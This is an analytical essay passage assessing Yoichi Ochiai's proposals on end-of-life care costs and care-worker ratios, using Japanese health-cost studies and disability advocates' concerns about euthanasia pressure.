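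The philosopher Kohei Saito, who advocates degrowth as a response to the climate crisis, thinks ownership is the main problem. His argument in *Techno-Capitalism and the Perfect Dictatorship* concerns techno-optimists in general and does not mention Ochiai. Saito writes that a new ruling class of technology owners extracts data and rent from everyone else. He argues that dictators once had to display their power, which gave people something to rebel against, but that algorithms can now steer people's desires while people still feel they are choosing freely. He also observes that productivity has grown slowly in rich countries despite rapid technical progress.

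The point about productivity is a useful challenge to AI+BI, which could only be funded by a huge rise in output. It could become out of date if AI produces that rise, but the point about ownership would then matter even more, because a few people would have more wealth to keep. Saito goes too far in claiming that the system runs so smoothly that it leaves "no points of resistance". At the Tokyo event, Tang described how Taiwan had used Polis, an online tool that maps where people agree and disagree, in public discussions about Uber and about rules for deepfake advertisements. In those cases, software gave citizens a way to influence how their government dealt with technology companies.

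## What did Ochiai say about old age and end-of-life care, and was he right?

The literary magazine *Bungakukai* published a conversation between Ochiai and Noritoshi Furuichi, a sociologist and novelist, in its January 2019 issue. Critics objected to two proposals in the conversation, one to end life-prolonging treatment in the last month of life and the other to remove it from public health insurance.

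Nobody can fairly say which proposal was Ochiai's and which was Furuichi's, or what either man later withdrew, without the exact wording of the exchange. But the proposals can still be judged, and they are quite different. Asking people whether they want a ventilator or a feeding tube in their last weeks leaves the choice with them, while ending insurance cover would make them pay for the treatment if they chose it.

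### How much does the last month cost?

The financial argument for both proposals assumes that treatment just before death takes up a large share of medical spending. Yuji Hiramatsu (2022), in *データヘルスが映し出す日本の終末期医療*, an article on health data and end-of-life medicine, traces this idea to a 1984 American study by Lubitz and Prihoda. They found that the roughly 6% of members of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who died in 1978 accounted for 28% of the scheme's spending that year.

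Hiramatsu cites an estimate that end-of-life care makes up about 20% of yearly medical spending on people aged 65 and over in Japan. This is weaker support for the proposals than it seems, because the estimate comes from research on the last year of life. Spread evenly over twelve months, 20% is about 1.7% a month. If the last month cost three times that year's monthly average, it would make up only 5% of spending on people aged 65 and over, and a smaller share of spending on the whole population.

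The savings would be less than even that 5%, because a dying person who turns down a ventilator still needs a bed, nursing and pain relief.

Hiramatsu's own research used insurance records from Shizuoka prefecture to estimate monthly costs over the last two years of life for more than 120,000 people. Costs generally rose as death approached, steeply for cancer and lung disease but much less for heart disease and chronic kidney disease. They then tended to fall in the month of death, mostly because people live through only half of that month on average. A critic who cited this fall as evidence that the last month of life is cheap would also be mistaken.

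Over the two years, average cancer costs were also more than six times as high for people aged 65 to 75 as for those aged 85 to 95, which doesn't fit the idea that very old patients have the largest bills. Part of the gap may be due to different cancer rates in the two groups, since the averages include people who did not have cancer.

### What the last four years look like

The last month of life looks even less important when costs are viewed over a longer period. *死亡前4年間（48か月）における医療費・介護費の年齢階級別分析*, a Kyoto University study by 中対, 糸島 and colleagues (2026), tracked costs over the last 48 months of life. It used insurance claims for 89,773 people in one prefecture who died between fiscal 2016 and 2023, and counted both medical costs and the cost of help with daily life under Japan's long-term care insurance.

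Medical costs roughly doubled from the second-last year of life to the last. Care costs rose more gradually and stayed high for years, especially among the oldest people. The table adds up the study's yearly averages for four age groups, in millions of yen per person.

| Age at death | Medical costs, last year | Medical costs, four years | Care costs, four years | Last year's medical costs as a share of all four-year costs |
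|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 47% |
| 75–79 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 37% |
| 85–89 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 29% |
| 95–99 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 18% |

For people who died in their late nineties, medical bills for the entire last year of life came to less than a fifth of the four-year total. Most of the money went on care, such as help with washing, eating and moving about. A government worried about the cost of very old people would do better to look at those years of care than at the final weeks in hospital.

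The study has no separate figure for the last month, because it groups costs into 12-month blocks. It also leaves out people insured through an employer and those whose records had a gap of three months or more. 中対 and colleagues therefore warn against applying the results to the whole country without checking them elsewhere. Still, the shift from medical to care costs with age is so large that it is unlikely to be peculiar to one prefecture.

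### Why counting back from death misleads

Suppose a hospital treats 100 old people for severe pneumonia, at a cost of one million yen each. Seventy recover and 30 die within the month. Nobody knew on the day of admission which 30 would die. An economist who counts backwards from the deaths might overlook this and call the 30 million yen spent on those patients in their last month of life a waste.

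Now suppose the doctors pick out the 40 patients who look most likely to die, and they are right about 25 of them. Refusing treatment to all 40 would save 40 million yen, but 15 people who would have recovered would die. Records that cover only the dead cannot show this loss, because those 15 people survived when the hospital treated them.

Some deaths are easier to predict than others. Japan's health ministry, 厚生労働省 (2006), describes several typical courses of dying, drawing on work by Naoki Ikegami and Shigeto Yonemura. People with dementia decline over a long period. A severe brain haemorrhage can bring someone to the end of life very quickly. People with chronic heart failure or chronic lung disease gradually get worse and have repeated crises, one of which usually kills them.

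Any rule about the final month is hardest to apply to the last group. A patient with heart failure may have survived several emergencies, and the fatal one can look much like the others when it starts. Doctors can often be more confident about the prognosis in advanced cancer, so a conversation about stopping treatment makes more sense there. That supports talking to individual patients about their illness, but gives little support to a general rule based on time.

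There may be ways to save money that don't require anybody to predict a death. Mayumi Imahori (2024), in *死亡前の転院・退院と医療費の関係性と最終入院時期の決定要因*, studied people aged 65 and over who died in one city between fiscal 2010 and 2012. Daily medical costs in the last twelve months of life were higher for people who spent more months in hospital, transferred between hospitals more often or were discharged more often. Sicker patients may move more often, so this does not prove that fewer transfers would save money. But a city could test whether better planning of hospital moves lowers costs without deciding whose life to stop prolonging.

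### Who would stop treatment?

The best argument for discussing the last month of life is that some people don't want a machine to keep them alive when they have no prospect of recovery, and a hospital that treats everybody by default may ignore their wishes. Asking these patients early, while they can still answer, would help them whether or not it saved public money.

Removing insurance cover is much harder to defend. In Japan, people aged 75 and over generally pay 10% of their medical costs, so a treatment costing one million yen would cost the patient at most about 100,000 yen. Without cover, the patient would have to pay the full million. Only richer families could afford that, so much of the saving would come from poorer patients going without treatment they wanted.

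The insurer would also have to decide when a treatment counted as end-of-life care. If it decided at the start, it would face the same prediction problem as the doctors in the pneumonia example. If it waited to see who died, bereaved families would get the full bill because the treatment had failed.

A defender of the proposal could rightly say that every public insurer has to set limits, since money spent on one patient is not available for another. An insurer may reasonably refuse to pay for a treatment that does very little good. But such a limit depends on what the treatment does for the patient, and the same ventilator might give one person two more days and another ten more years.

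This is largely why disabled people have reason to worry. Many of them live for years with equipment that other people associate with dying. On 28 November 2018, before the *Bungakukai* conversation appeared, five Japanese disability and patient organisations held an emergency meeting on euthanasia and "death with dignity". The speakers included a doctor who has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The title of their 2019 report, *安楽死・尊厳死の問題点と介助者確保について*, indicates that the meeting also dealt with how to secure enough personal assistants.

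Those two subjects should be considered together because a person who can't get help at home at night may turn down a ventilator that they would have accepted with an assistant in the next room. Officials could record this as a free choice, even though the person refused largely because of a staff shortage.

The same disagreement came up again in July 2020, after news reports that a woman with ALS in Kyoto had been killed at her own request. Yasuhiko Funago, a member of parliament who has ALS, wrote in response that building a society that protects the "right to live" mattered more than a "right to die". Shunsuke Akiba (2021) quotes him in *「生きる権利」と「死ぬ権利」は背中合わせか？*, an article on whether these rights are two sides of the same coin.

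Akiba points out that supporters of a right to die also use the phrase "right to live". They mean living as oneself until the end, which for them includes the right to die before illness takes that self away. Funago uses the phrase to reject that argument. Neither man was replying to Ochiai, but the distinction applies to the proposals in *Bungakukai*. Respect for a patient's idea of a good life can justify stopping treatment when the patient asks, but not raising the price until the patient gives up.

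Public cost makes the pressure worse. If a computer arranged society to minimize total spending, it would count an early death as a saving, and old people can see that. Refusing treatment out of a feeling of having become too expensive is a different decision from refusing it after having had enough.

### Can one carer look after 50 people?

Ochiai's article in the February 2019 issue of *Voice* is about the daily work of care, which accounts for the larger part of the cost. According to FPCJ, he argued that Japanese society was already in a "fighting retreat" as its birth rate fell, and that the old plan of building more infrastructure for a growing population would no longer work. He wanted robots, AI and fast mobile networks to make up for the shortage of workers.

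His main example was dementia. He wrote that people in Japan tend to keep those with dementia away from smartphones and the internet, while carers in countries such as the Netherlands give them cheap tablets. He also wrote that one carer can support up to 15 people in Japan but up to 40 or 50 in the Netherlands.

FPCJ gives no source for these ratios and doesn't define "support", so it's unclear whether better technology explains the difference between them. The ratio depends heavily on the definition. A nursing home with 60 residents and 20 carers has three residents for every carer it employs. If five carers are on duty during the day, each looks after 12 residents, and if two are on duty at night, each looks after 30. The same home could therefore report a ratio of 3, 12 or 30 with the same technology.

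The residents also have to be comparable. A carer who checks on 50 people living fairly independently does a different job from one who feeds and washes 15 people with advanced dementia.

In an eight-hour shift, a carer with 15 people has 32 minutes for each of them, and a carer with 45 has less than 11. If each person needs 20 minutes of physical help, the second carer can't provide it, however good the software is. A tablet can't take somebody to the toilet, though it may keep them occupied or let them talk to their family.

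Technology could still raise the ratio for some parts of the work. A sensor that detects when a resident gets out of bed might let one night worker watch over more rooms, and software might shorten the time carers spend on records. Raising the ratio is harder with machines that touch people. A lifting robot may protect a carer's back but take longer than lifting by hand, because somebody has to fetch it, fit it and reassure the person in it. The robot could still be well worth having, since carers with fewer injuries may stay in the job longer, but it would not let one carer do the work of three.

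To measure the equipment's effect, researchers would need to follow the same nursing homes before and after they buy it, and record staff hours, injuries, falls and how residents feel about it. Comparing one ratio from each of two countries cannot separate the effect of the tablets from differences in staffing rules, buildings and residents' health.

Ochiai also complained in the article that Japan spends too much on bringing IT closer to people, and wrote that "it is important for people to approach tech". This may be good advice for a care home manager who still keeps records on paper, but it is poor advice for a person with dementia, who may find a new device harder to learn every month. It also seems to conflict with his own best work, the self-driving wheelchairs and the captioning display, which are useful because engineers fitted the machine to the person.
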